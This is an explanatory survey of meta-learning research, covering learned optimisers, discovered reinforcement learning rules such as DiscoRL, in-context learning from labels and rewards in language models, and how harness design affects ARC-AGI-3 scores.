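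When a program can generate so many tasks, most of them are useless to an agent at any given time. If the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, every attempt earns the same reward, and the outer loop gets no information about which actions were better. Bauer and colleagues therefore used an automatic curriculum that favoured tasks slightly beyond the agent's current ability. According to Moeini and colleagues, this greatly reduced the amount of experience the agent needed. Hoppmann and Scholz list the curriculum among the techniques that made training at this scale work, along with distillation, in which a new network first learns to imitate one that has already been trained.

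The best learning rule depends on how often each task occurs in training. With this curriculum, those frequencies depend on the agent's own progress, so the designers wrote the task generator and the rule for selecting tasks but did not set the resulting task distribution.

Bauer and colleagues' *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares how quickly its agent and people adapt to a new task. This comparison does not establish how the agent adapts, because long practice in worlds from one generator could teach it habits that save time there but would be useless elsewhere.

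Moeini and colleagues think that the later agents run more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms than the early ones, but cannot explain why the later agents generalise more widely. The experiments on regression and scrambled digits suggest that the number of tasks and the size of the memory may explain it. They do not show which rule a large agent has learned once it stops relying on memorised tasks.

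Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, tried to make the training tasks share as little structure as possible. Their generator, AnyMDP, produces Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning task. Each one is a table that lists where each action leads and what reward it brings. After training on many of these tables, their model could learn kinds of task that were not in the training set. But they also found that broader generalisation may require more varied training and more time to adapt to each new task.

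Bayesian reasoning would predict the second drawback. If an agent has learned in training that a hidden goal is always in one of four cells, it will find the goal after 2.5 tries on average. If the goal could be in any of 81 cells, an equally good agent needs 41. The first agent is faster because it assumes more, but if it searches only those four cells, it will never find a goal anywhere else. Wang, Shao and colleagues conclude that developers who want general learners should care more about an agent's eventual performance than about how much it learns from its first few attempts. By that standard, the fact that the Adaptive Agent adapts at human speed is weak evidence of generality, since an agent can also adapt quickly because its new tasks closely resemble its old ones.

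## Can the rule that updates a network's weights be learned?

Most of the systems described so far learn with frozen weights, but a learned rule can also update the weights of another network, as in the work of Bengio and colleagues around 1990. That network can then train for hundreds of millions of steps and keep what it learns, and the same rule can train any number of networks. Later researchers tried to learn the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, and then the reinforcement learning algorithm itself.

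### Learned optimisers

Gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same step size. Adam, the usual replacement, also divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's slopes have been. If one weight's slope is steadily 10 and another's is 0.1, gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far, while Adam moves both about equally. A learned optimiser replaces such formulas with a network:

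w ← w + g_φ(∇L(w), earlier slopes)

The outer loop adjusts the optimiser's own weights φ so that the networks the optimiser trains reach a lower loss. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained such an optimiser using gradient descent as the outer loop.

The largest attempt was Google's *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). For each weight matrix, an LSTM generates the weights of a tiny network, which computes the update for every weight in that matrix. The training tasks included image classifiers, autoencoders and transformers of many sizes, and meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO had no settings to tune and was more than 16 times faster than Adam with a tuned step size on over 14% of their test tasks.

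These claims did not hold up well. In an independent evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), VeLO was not faster than its competitors and did not reliably find better solutions. Users must also set the number of training steps in advance, and this setting matters because VeLO uses the fraction of training that remains to compute its updates.

Hand-written optimisers have also improved. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), AdamW, a variant of Adam, is still the standard for training language models. Its main challenger, Muon, is also hand-written. Adam treats the entries of a weight matrix as unrelated numbers, while Muon uses the structure of the whole matrix. Muon trains models with billions of weights at roughly twice AdamW's computational efficiency, and developers already use it for large models such as the Kimi K2 line.

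Learned optimisers now take much less computation to produce. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) presents ELO-Celo2, whose meta-training used only four small image tasks and a network with a single layer of 32 units. It nevertheless outperformed well-tuned AdamW on much larger image and language tasks. On a language model with 1.3 billion weights, however, Muon, a human-designed optimiser newer than AdamW, reached the lowest loss. Muon had also helped to train ELO-Celo2, because meta-training relied on a hand-written optimiser as an expert and Muon worked best in that role.

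### Learning what to predict

An optimiser follows the gradient of a loss that people wrote, and in reinforcement learning that loss contains most of the algorithm. Temporal-difference learning, for example, specifies that an agent should predict its future reward and how it should correct that prediction. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), in which meta-training determines both what the agent predicts and how it corrects its predictions.

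An LPG agent has a policy and also produces a list of numbers y for each state, with no assigned meaning. The learned rule is an LSTM with about 200,000 weights. Its inputs at each step are the reward, an end-of-episode flag, the discount factor, the probability of the action taken, and y for the current and next states (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*). The LSTM processes 20 steps at a time, from last to first, so that a late reward can affect the update for an earlier action. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, TD needed three journeys to bring information about the reward back to A, whereas a backward pass can do this in one.

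These inputs do not include the agent's observations, so a rule trained in one environment can be used in another with entirely different observations. LPG was trained on simple tasks such as grid worlds and could then train agents on Atari video games.

### How DiscoRL discovers a rule

DiscoRL, developed at Google DeepMind and published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025), extended this approach with far more complex training environments and agents that make more kinds of prediction.

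Each agent outputs a policy π(s), a list y(s) that depends on the state, and a list z(s, a) that depends on the state and an action. The lists y and z have no preset meaning. The agent also outputs two quantities with preset meanings, an estimate of each action's value and an auxiliary prediction about the policy.

The learned rule is called the meta-network, and its weights are η. It receives a short stretch of the agent's outputs, with the rewards and the ends of episodes, and processes them backwards. Its own outputs are targets for the policy and the two lists, marked with hats. The agent's weights θ then change by gradient descent to reduce

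L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

where D measures the distance between two probability distributions, and L_aux covers the two outputs with a preset meaning.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each. It tries the first and gets a reward, so the meta-network sets a target probability of 0.8 for that action. The agent's network computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the current probability minus the target, which is −0.3 for the first action and 0.3 for the second. A gradient step of size 1 therefore raises the first score and lowers the second by 0.3 each, which increases the probability of the first action from 0.5 to about 0.65.

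At the start of meta-training, the meta-network's weights are random, so its targets are useless. The outer loop improves them by computing how the agent's later reward J depends on η:

∇_η J = E[(∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)]

The first factor measures how a change in the rule would have changed the agent's weights, and the second measures how a change in those weights would affect its reward. If the first action in the example always gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, the updated agent receives an average reward of 0.65. With a target of 0.9, it would have received 0.69, so the outer loop changes η to produce higher targets after experience like this.

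In practice, the calculation runs back through a window of several updates. Goldie and colleagues note that cutting such calculations short biases the result, but longer ones tend to become unstable. Many agents share the meta-network, each in its own environment, and the outer loop combines what it learns from all of them. After discovering the rule, the researchers freeze η and use the rule to train new agents from random weights.

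### Results on old and new games

Oh and colleagues first used 57 Atari games to discover a rule called Disco57. According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article, agents trained with Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on these games, higher than with any published hand-written rule. An interquartile mean is the average after removing the highest and lowest quarters of scores. Atari scores are normally scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human reference player gets 1.

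The rule was discovered on these games, so results on other environments are better evidence that it is a general algorithm. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, whose games it had never trained on, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. It came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack, without the custom rewards or subtasks that people often add for this game. Earlier in-context agents struggled with unfamiliar ProcGen games, but the tests differ because those agents had to adapt within their context, while DiscoRL trains a new network on the new game.

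A second rule, Disco103, added the 16 ProcGen games and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, to the training environments. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on all the other benchmarks. It reached human-level performance on Crafter and came close to the best result on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, which belonged to MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model. Oh and colleagues conclude that more numerous and varied environments produce better rules. The comparison between these two rules is not a clean test of variety, however, because Disco103 also used more agents and computation:

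| Rule | Training environments | Agents | TPU cores | Hours | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 | 128 | 1,024 | 64 | 65,536 |
| Disco103 | 103 | 206 | 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 |

The best Atari rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game, equal to three ordinary training runs of 200 million steps. Discovery was efficient by that measure, since human designers run many more experiments, but the total over 57 games was about 34 billion steps.

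Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tested the released Disco103 rule on a much smaller scale. The agents were small networks that received a few numbers or the game console's memory instead of images, and they trained for only 4 million steps. These are the average scores of five agents per method. DQN is the hand-written baseline, and the first two columns belong to a new rule that Gaspard trained, before and after its meta-training:

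| Task | New rule, untrained | New rule, trained | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between agents. The *Nature* results used larger agents, image inputs and far longer training, so the two findings are compatible. Together they show that whether a rule is "state of the art" depends on the type of agent and the amount of experience.

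Gaspard's own rule was trained without human-designed games, on 16 environments in which random networks determined the next state and reward for each action. Meta-training improved the rule's performance on all six tasks in the table, although none of them closely resembled the training environments. The rule still performed worse than DQN on every task. The experiment used a single discovery run and less than 1% of Disco57's experience, so it cannot show whether more training would allow the rule to match DQN.

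### What the discovered rule computes

The predictions y and z differed from ordinary value estimates. *Paper Notes* reports that they often rose sharply before important events such as large rewards, and contained information about how random the agent's future choices would be. They also depended on different parts of the image from those that mattered most for the policy and the value estimate. Altering the predictions for future states strongly changed the targets for the current state. The rule had therefore learned to bootstrap, which means using later predictions to correct earlier ones, as in TD. In DiscoRL, nobody had programmed that use of y and z or decided what they should predict.

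This analysis concerned Disco57. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined a part of Disco103 that works more like RL². The meta-network has a recurrent state that persists across updates throughout an agent's training. Even with η frozen, the rule can therefore update an agent differently depending on that agent's history.

To find out what this state does, Luo trained agents on Catch, a simple game with a falling ball and a paddle, and multiplied all rewards by a constant. With the state intact, agents learned the game well with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the state to zero after every update, they succeeded only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The state evidently helped the rule cope with small rewards. But resetting the state made no such difference in a version of Breakout, so its role depends on the task.

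Luo also reversed the effects of the actions in Catch partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN when the agents' replay buffers, which store past experience for training, had different capacities. With equal capacities, DQN did slightly better, so Disco103's apparent advantage came from a setting that people chose rather than from the learned rule.

Learning is also harder when other agents learn at the same time, because each one changes the environment for the others. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 in cooperative tasks and reported two outcomes that good single-agent results had not predicted. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the trained agent scored 0.12 lower than before training when paired with its original, untrained partner, a decline that the team's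 score did not show. In a cooking game, by contrast, agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, against 2.99 for agents trained with a hand-written algorithm, which did better with the partners they had trained with.

### What people still fixed

DiscoRL learns more of the algorithm than LPG, but people designed everything around the meta-network. They chose the agent's architecture, the number and form of its predictions, and the two outputs with a preset meaning. They also decided that the meta-network would produce targets and the agent would approach them by gradient descent. Finally, they chose the meta-network's inputs, leaving out raw observations so that the same rule can train agents with very different observations and actions.

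The designers also chose the environments, the length of each agent's training and the outer objective, which was reward. Nearly all the evidence comes from games with a limited set of discrete actions. It is a weak guide to robots, which need continuous movements, or to tasks where reward is hard to define.

### Rules written as readable code

A meta-network is hard to inspect, so some researchers search for rules in the form of programs. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had language models write the loss function and any additional networks it needed. The policy network, optimiser and training loop stayed fixed.

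Their outer loop is an evolutionary search. In each round, a language model either rewrites one component of an existing program or combines two programs. The new program trains agents on five tasks, five times each, and replaces a weaker program if its average score is at least as high as that of the current population. To encourage unfamiliar algorithms, the researchers banned actor-critic methods, TD errors and bootstrapping. Each round took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so ten rounds took about 1,200 GPU-hours.

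The two best programs, both written by GPT-5.2, learn a model of the environment and plan a few steps ahead. Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the programs' constants further, then compared them with four hand-written algorithms on ten tasks. At least one program had the highest average on three tasks, and both tied for the maximum on two more. On Swimmer, which was not among the five search tasks, the better program scored 248 against 95 for the best hand-written algorithm. But on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it scored 1,604 against 4,595.

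These figures describe the best point in each run. The programs often reached good performance and then lost it, so a user who trained to the end could do much worse. Adding a value estimate learned by TD to one program lowered its peak scores on three tasks but made them more consistent between runs, which suggests that the banned methods would have been useful. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the programs recombine known ideas and contain no fundamentally new form of update.

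Goldie and colleagues compared the ways of finding a rule more directly. They applied them to several parts of reinforcement learning, including LPG, a learned loss and learned optimisers. Besides training a network and asking a language model for code, they tried distilling a trained network into a second network or into a formula. Their overall ratings were:

| Method | Experience needed | Time to find the rule | Speed in use | Legibility | Handles complex rules |
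|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a network | High | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Distil into a network of equal size | No extra | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Distil into a formula | No extra | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
| Language model writes code | Low | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

Searching with a language model takes little experience because the model proposes plausible programs, so researchers test only tens of candidates. The search that found Lion, an optimiser written as a formula, evaluated 30,000 candidates. In the experiment on the learned loss, the language model's code did worse than the trained network on the training tasks but best on new ones. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to the code's similarity to PPO, the hand-written algorithm the search started from.

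Needing a program to start from is also a limitation. For LPG, they found no suitable one because LPG's predictions have no preset meaning, so they did not use the language model there. The language model also failed badly on one version of OPEN, a learned optimiser with about 20 inputs, such as the share of training completed and whether a neuron has become inactive. On another version, its code did better than the network on new tasks, but the code was nearly the same as Adam and needed a step size tuned for each task.

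The comparison used only one meta-training run per rule and relied on subjective ratings of legibility. It also used an older language model (o3-mini), so newer models may change the results. The results still match the other evidence in that the readable rules stayed close to known algorithms, while DiscoRL's less familiar predictions came from a network that researchers have only partly explained.

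## Do large language models learn from examples and rewards in their prompts?

The outer loop behind Disco103 was built to produce a learner, while large language models picked up in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. It was unclear whether the examples in a prompt taught these models anything. Given a few English sentences with Spanish translations, a model will translate the next sentence, but *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) points out that the pairs do not fully specify how to translate. The model already knows Spanish from training, and the examples only indicate which skill to use. The paper contrasts this with "real learning" in context, where a model infers a new function from a very wide range of possibilities.

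### Random labels and flipped labels

In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues tested whether language models learn a task from the labels in their prompts. They gave several models, including GPT-3, prompts with sixteen labelled examples of a task, such as judging whether a review is positive, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. A model that learned the task from the labels should have done much worse, but accuracy usually fell by only a few percentage points. The examples still helped because they showed what kind of text to expect, which labels were possible and how to format the answer.

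In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues instead reversed the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt was marked negative and every negative one positive. Small models mostly ignored this and kept answering according to the ordinary meaning of the words. The largest models followed the reversed labels, picking up a rule that contradicted their training. Measured against the true labels, they scored well below the 50% that guessing would give.

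The odds calculation that Xie and colleagues used for concepts makes the two results easier to reconcile. Suppose a model initially favours the ordinary meaning of the labels over the reversed one by 1,000 to 1, and gives each label a 90% chance of being correct under whichever meaning holds. Each reversed label then multiplies the odds of the reversed meaning by 9. After three such examples the ordinary meaning is still slightly more likely, but after four the odds favour the reversed meaning by more than 6 to 1. If the labels are random, about half agree with the ordinary meaning and half disagree, so the factors of 9 cancel and the odds are still around 1,000 to 1 after sixteen examples. In this simplified picture, Min and colleagues' models could have been using the labels.

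Accuracy can also hide an effect, since a model whose confidence in "positive" falls from 95% to 60% still gives the same answer. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore studied how the models' probabilities changed as examples were added. The predictions almost always depended on the labels, and models could learn truly new tasks. But the models had trouble fully overcoming preferences from their training text, and they did not weight all the information in the context equally. Least squares, by comparison, has no earlier preferences and weights all examples equally.

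Theoretical work tends to support the view that models recognise tasks from training rather than learn new ones. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model with frozen weights can learn those tasks efficiently from examples. They concluded that in this setting in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it. This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that the mixture already contains the task, which leaves the model little to find out except which task it is.

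In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), Adrian de Wynter concluded that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but of a limited kind. In large-scale tests, accuracy became less sensitive to the choice of model and the wording of the prompt as the number of examples grew. It remained sensitive to shifts between the examples and the test cases, and it varied widely between tasks that were formally similar. Gao and Gao's circuit suggests one reason for this unevenness, since it worked only with classes that the model already represented in a usable form.

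### Language models at the slot machines

A model that learns from rewards instead of labelled examples must also decide what to try.

Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this in 2024 by describing bandit problems in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the harder version, one option gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, and the model typically chose 100 times. The researchers tried many kinds of prompt, but only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step and replaced the raw list of past choices with a summary of how often it had chosen each option and the average reward.

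The models usually failed by settling on an option too early. The best option pays nothing on its first try 40% of the time. A player who then abandons it and stays with one of the others loses an average of 0.2 coins per choice, or about 20 over the whole game. Training a model to predict text, unlike training RL², does not directly push it to retry an option that paid nothing at first. The successful prompt also supplied the counts that RL² had to learn to keep.

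Giovanni Monea and colleagues, also in 2024, tested classification instead of bandits. In one task the model had to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, and after each guess it learned only whether the guess was right. This feedback is much less informative than a labelled example, since a wrong guess rules out only one category. Simply adding every guess and its result to the prompt failed badly, which the researchers blamed on poor exploration. They then built each new prompt from a random selection of earlier correct guesses. With this method, a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights improved from 17.2% to 66.0% accuracy.

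The whole system learned from reward alone in this experiment, but it is less clear how much of that learning the model did. The random selection supplied the variety that the model's own choices lacked. A hand-written filter removed the failures, which left a list of messages with correct labels in the prompt and reduced the reinforcement learning problem to ordinary learning from examples.

### Scores in the prompt

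A year later, *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) still judged that pretrained language models could not compete with standard algorithms on bandits and often depended on such artificial help. The researchers removed most of that help and chose tasks whose answers are written text.

The model answers a question, and a program gives the answer a numerical score, labeled "Reward". The next prompt includes the question, the answer, its score and an instruction. After many rounds, the prompt contains all the earlier answers, including bad ones, with their scores. In one version, the instruction alternates between asking for an answer unlike any before and asking for the best possible answer based on the highest-scoring ones. In the other, the model decides which of the two to do.

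One test was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, a solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of 100 puzzles with a single short piece of reasoning. These are the results after 50 attempts, counting a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right:

| Method | What later attempts can draw on | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | Nothing | 49% |
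| Self-Refine | The model's written feedback | 47% |
| Reflexion | The model's written reflections | 44% |
| Scores, model chooses when to explore | All answers with their rewards | 84% |
| Scores, alternating instructions | All answers with their rewards | 90% |

GPT-4.1 also produced the rewards, by rating from 0 to 3 how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. So no outside information entered the prompt, and the improvement must have come from knowledge the model already had. Judging a half-finished solution may be easier than finding a complete one. The improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model can learn something new from reward.

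In control experiments, performance dropped when Song and colleagues set all rewards to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. It was also much worse when they asked for a different answer each time and showed no rewards, so the gain did not come merely from trying more varied answers. But always asking for the best answer worked about as well as the full method, so these tasks evidently needed little of the deliberate exploration that models had failed at on bandits.

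Two further tests used rewards from outside the model. In ScienceWorld, a text game with 30 scientific tasks, GPT-4.1 mini received points for completing parts of an experiment, and with enough attempts the reward loop did about 20% better than the alternatives. In the other test, models wrote the abstracts of papers published after their training data ended and were rewarded for overlap with the wording of the real abstracts. Independent attempts and Reflexion soon stopped improving, while the reward loop kept improving over 200 rounds. This is the best evidence in the study, because information about the real abstracts could reach the model only through the rewards. However, the overlap measure does not penalise extra words, so longer abstracts could account for some of the improvement.

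The reward loop's advantage over written feedback was less consistent on mathematics competitions than Song and colleagues claim. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the problems from one competition with the loop, 23% with Reflexion and 9% unaided. In its long reasoning mode, the same model solved 60% with either the loop or Reflexion, and on a second competition it solved 80% with the loop and 83% with Self-Refine. Phi-4, a smaller model, did no better with the loop than with Reflexion on either competition.

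Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads in Qwen3-32B as it worked on a writing task. Of 2,048 heads, 597 attended significantly more to either high-scoring or low-scoring answers, compared with about 100 expected by chance. They did not switch off any of these heads, whereas Demircan and colleagues did switch off the features in Llama that resembled temporal-difference errors. If better answers tend to come later in the prompt, heads that attend more to recent text would show the same correlation. Song and colleagues call their overall case a "duck test", meaning that the model behaves as a reinforcement learner would, but such a test can't distinguish one learning algorithm from another.

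### Training a language model over several attempts

All these experiments used existing models without further training. Developers can also train a language model to make better use of its earlier attempts, using nearly the same objective as RL².

Standard reinforcement learning for language models usually scores each attempt separately, which discourages attempts that fail but reveal useful information. Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task. It can follow a familiar plan that works 40% of the time, or it can spend the first attempt exploring, fail, and then succeed on the second 90% of the time.

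| What training rewards | Familiar plan twice | Look around, then act |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt alone | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total over both attempts | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Last attempt only | 0.4 | 0.9 |

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains on long-term reward across episodes, as in the second row, and cites RL² as a predecessor. Agents trained this way produced more varied attempts than agents trained by standard reinforcement learning, and performed better as well. *MAGE* (2026) uses the third row. Its agent plays N episodes against the same opponent or on the same task, and after each one it writes a reflection that goes into a memory M. The policy for episode n is

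π_θ(a | s, Mₙ₋₁)

and the outer loop adjusts θ according to the reward in episode N. In Beck and colleagues' objective, this amounts to counting only the last episode of the trial, whereas RL² counts them all. The opponents come from a pool, which makes the pool part of the task distribution.

The text memory does the job that the hidden state did in RL². But RL² began with random weights and had to learn everything from its bandits and mazes, whereas a language model can already read the rules of a game, make a plausible first move and describe what went wrong. Meta-training mainly has to teach it when to accept a worse attempt now for a better one later. This head start may be why the method looks practical on tasks far richer than RL²'s, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the final learning ability came from meta-training.

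Models can also learn to explore by imitation, as they did in algorithm distillation. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* reports that in 2025 Fahim Tajwar and colleagues trained models on recorded interactions from many environments so that the models would learn the exploration strategies in the recordings.

Yuxiao Qu and colleagues applied the idea to a single long answer, also in 2025, and called it meta-reinforcement fine-tuning. They divided a chain of reasoning into blocks and treated each block as an episode. Besides the reward for a correct final answer, a block earns a bonus equal to the change it makes in the chance of success:

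bⱼ = P(correct | blocks 1 to j) − P(correct | blocks 1 to j − 1)

A block that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.2, and a further block that lowers it to 0.45 gets a penalty of 0.05. Training thus favours steady progress over long reasoning that doesn't improve the chance. These bonuses never appear in the model's context while it reasons, so it isn't learning from rewards there. The method uses the mathematics of meta-reinforcement learning to teach a model how to search.

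### Games without instructions

Unlike in all the tasks so far, the model isn't told its goal in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026. The agent receives a text version of each frame and the number of the current level, and it has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. Moving to a new level is almost the only sign of success. This makes the games a fair test of learning an unfamiliar environment by interacting with it.

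The score depends on how much interaction the agent needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level earns

min(1, (h / a)²)

where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 60% of the games.

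At the launch, people could solve every game, but no leading model reached 1%. One common error that spring was mistaking a new game for a familiar one. The Decoder, in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, describes how GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves as a result. Like the small models in the experiments with reversed labels, it relied on what it had learned in training despite contrary evidence.

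Part of the problem was the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, returns its actions to the game and decides what stays in the context. In July 2026, OpenAI pointed out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect with a newer model.

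That model was GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had run the model with two harnesses on games kept from the public. The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
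|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The most often quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. At equal effort, the gap between the columns ranges from 36 to 80 points.

The model has the same weights in both columns, so the gap comes from how much of its own experience is available to it at the next move, not from what it learned in training. Laskin and colleagues' transformers likewise failed to learn when their context was too short to show improvement. More reasoning helped Astra a lot under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the other, perhaps because much of the extra effort went into reconstructing lost conclusions.

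The lower score still matters because the Standard harness tests a skill that a good learner also needs, which is deciding what to write down before knowing what will matter. Astra's notes were compact, with a shorthand it made up for objects, controls and planned moves, but its best score with them was less than two thirds of the maximum. ARC Prize thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

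The higher score also doesn't depend on hints about the games. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, distinguishes harnesses built for the benchmark from general settings available to every customer, and accepts the general settings. A harness built for the benchmark can raise scores on familiar games without helping on new ones. In March, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game the harness was made for, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

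The comparison changes two things at once, so it doesn't show which feature of the Provider Adapter matters most. The last row of the table suggests that retained reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap. If "none" means that the model did little or no private reasoning, it had little to retain, yet the gap was still more than 60 points.

The number of actions is more informative about learning than the score. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. So it needed less experience of each game, although there was no limit on how long it could think between moves. The median is also an easier standard than the one The Decoder described at the launch, the second-best of ten first-time players.

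It is still hard to tell whether this is learning or recognition, for the same reason as with labelled examples. Developers trained the later models after the format of the games had become public. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, The Decoder's report on an earlier record, compares Claude Opus 5's jump to 30.2% with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 gained far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't identify what Anthropic used. Learning in the prompt would still be real after such training, but the training would amount to meta-training on tasks close to the test, so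 the high scores would be weaker evidence about other kinds of environments.

By late 2026 near-perfect scores were no longer unusual. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. It does not name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 is close to the Provider Adapter score. Scores under the Standard harness were lower and ranked the models differently, according to a news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It lists 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with a provider's adapter. If these figures are right, scores depended less on context management than they had in September, but still depended on it heavily.

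The ARC-AGI-3 games are also a limited test of learning from reward because, unlike the bandits of 2024, they are deterministic. One careful observation can show what an action does in a given situation, whereas a single pull of a slot machine reveals very little about its average payout. A model could therefore score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still give up on the best machine too soon in a bandit task.

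## What do designers still specify once the learning rule is learned?

A person who wants UCB to explore more raises the constant c in its bonus for uncertainty. RL² has no such constant. Its way of exploring depends on thousands of weights at once, so a designer who wants more exploration has to change something about the training and see what happens. There are six main things to change:

| What designers set | Experiment | Effect on the learned rule |
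|---|---|---|
| Architecture and memory | Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM instead of a transformer on the same regression problems | The rule favoured recent examples and made much larger errors |
| Feedback the network receives | Wang and colleagues (2016) removed the reward from the network's inputs in a bandit task | Performance fell to chance |
| Outer objective | Laskin and colleagues trained networks on the same bandits, either for reward or to imitate UCB | Only the imitator coped when the good arms became the bad ones |
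| Outer optimiser | Duan and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised imitation of the Gittins method | The same architecture now played long bandits as well as Gittins |
| Task distribution or training records | Raventós and colleagues raised the number of regression tasks from 64 to 32,768 | The rule changed from matching stored tasks to something close to ridge regression |
| Moment of freezing | Singh and colleagues kept training long after in-context learning had peaked | The network came to rely on labels stored in its weights |

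Some of these settings are hard to change one at a time. To study the effect of memory length, Mo and colleagues trained separate Q-learning networks, each with a different context length, from 1 to 80 transitions. They kept the number of tasks and weight updates the same, but the longest context supplied 80 times as many transitions per task as the shortest. Any difference between the networks could therefore come from the extra data, the longer memory, or both.

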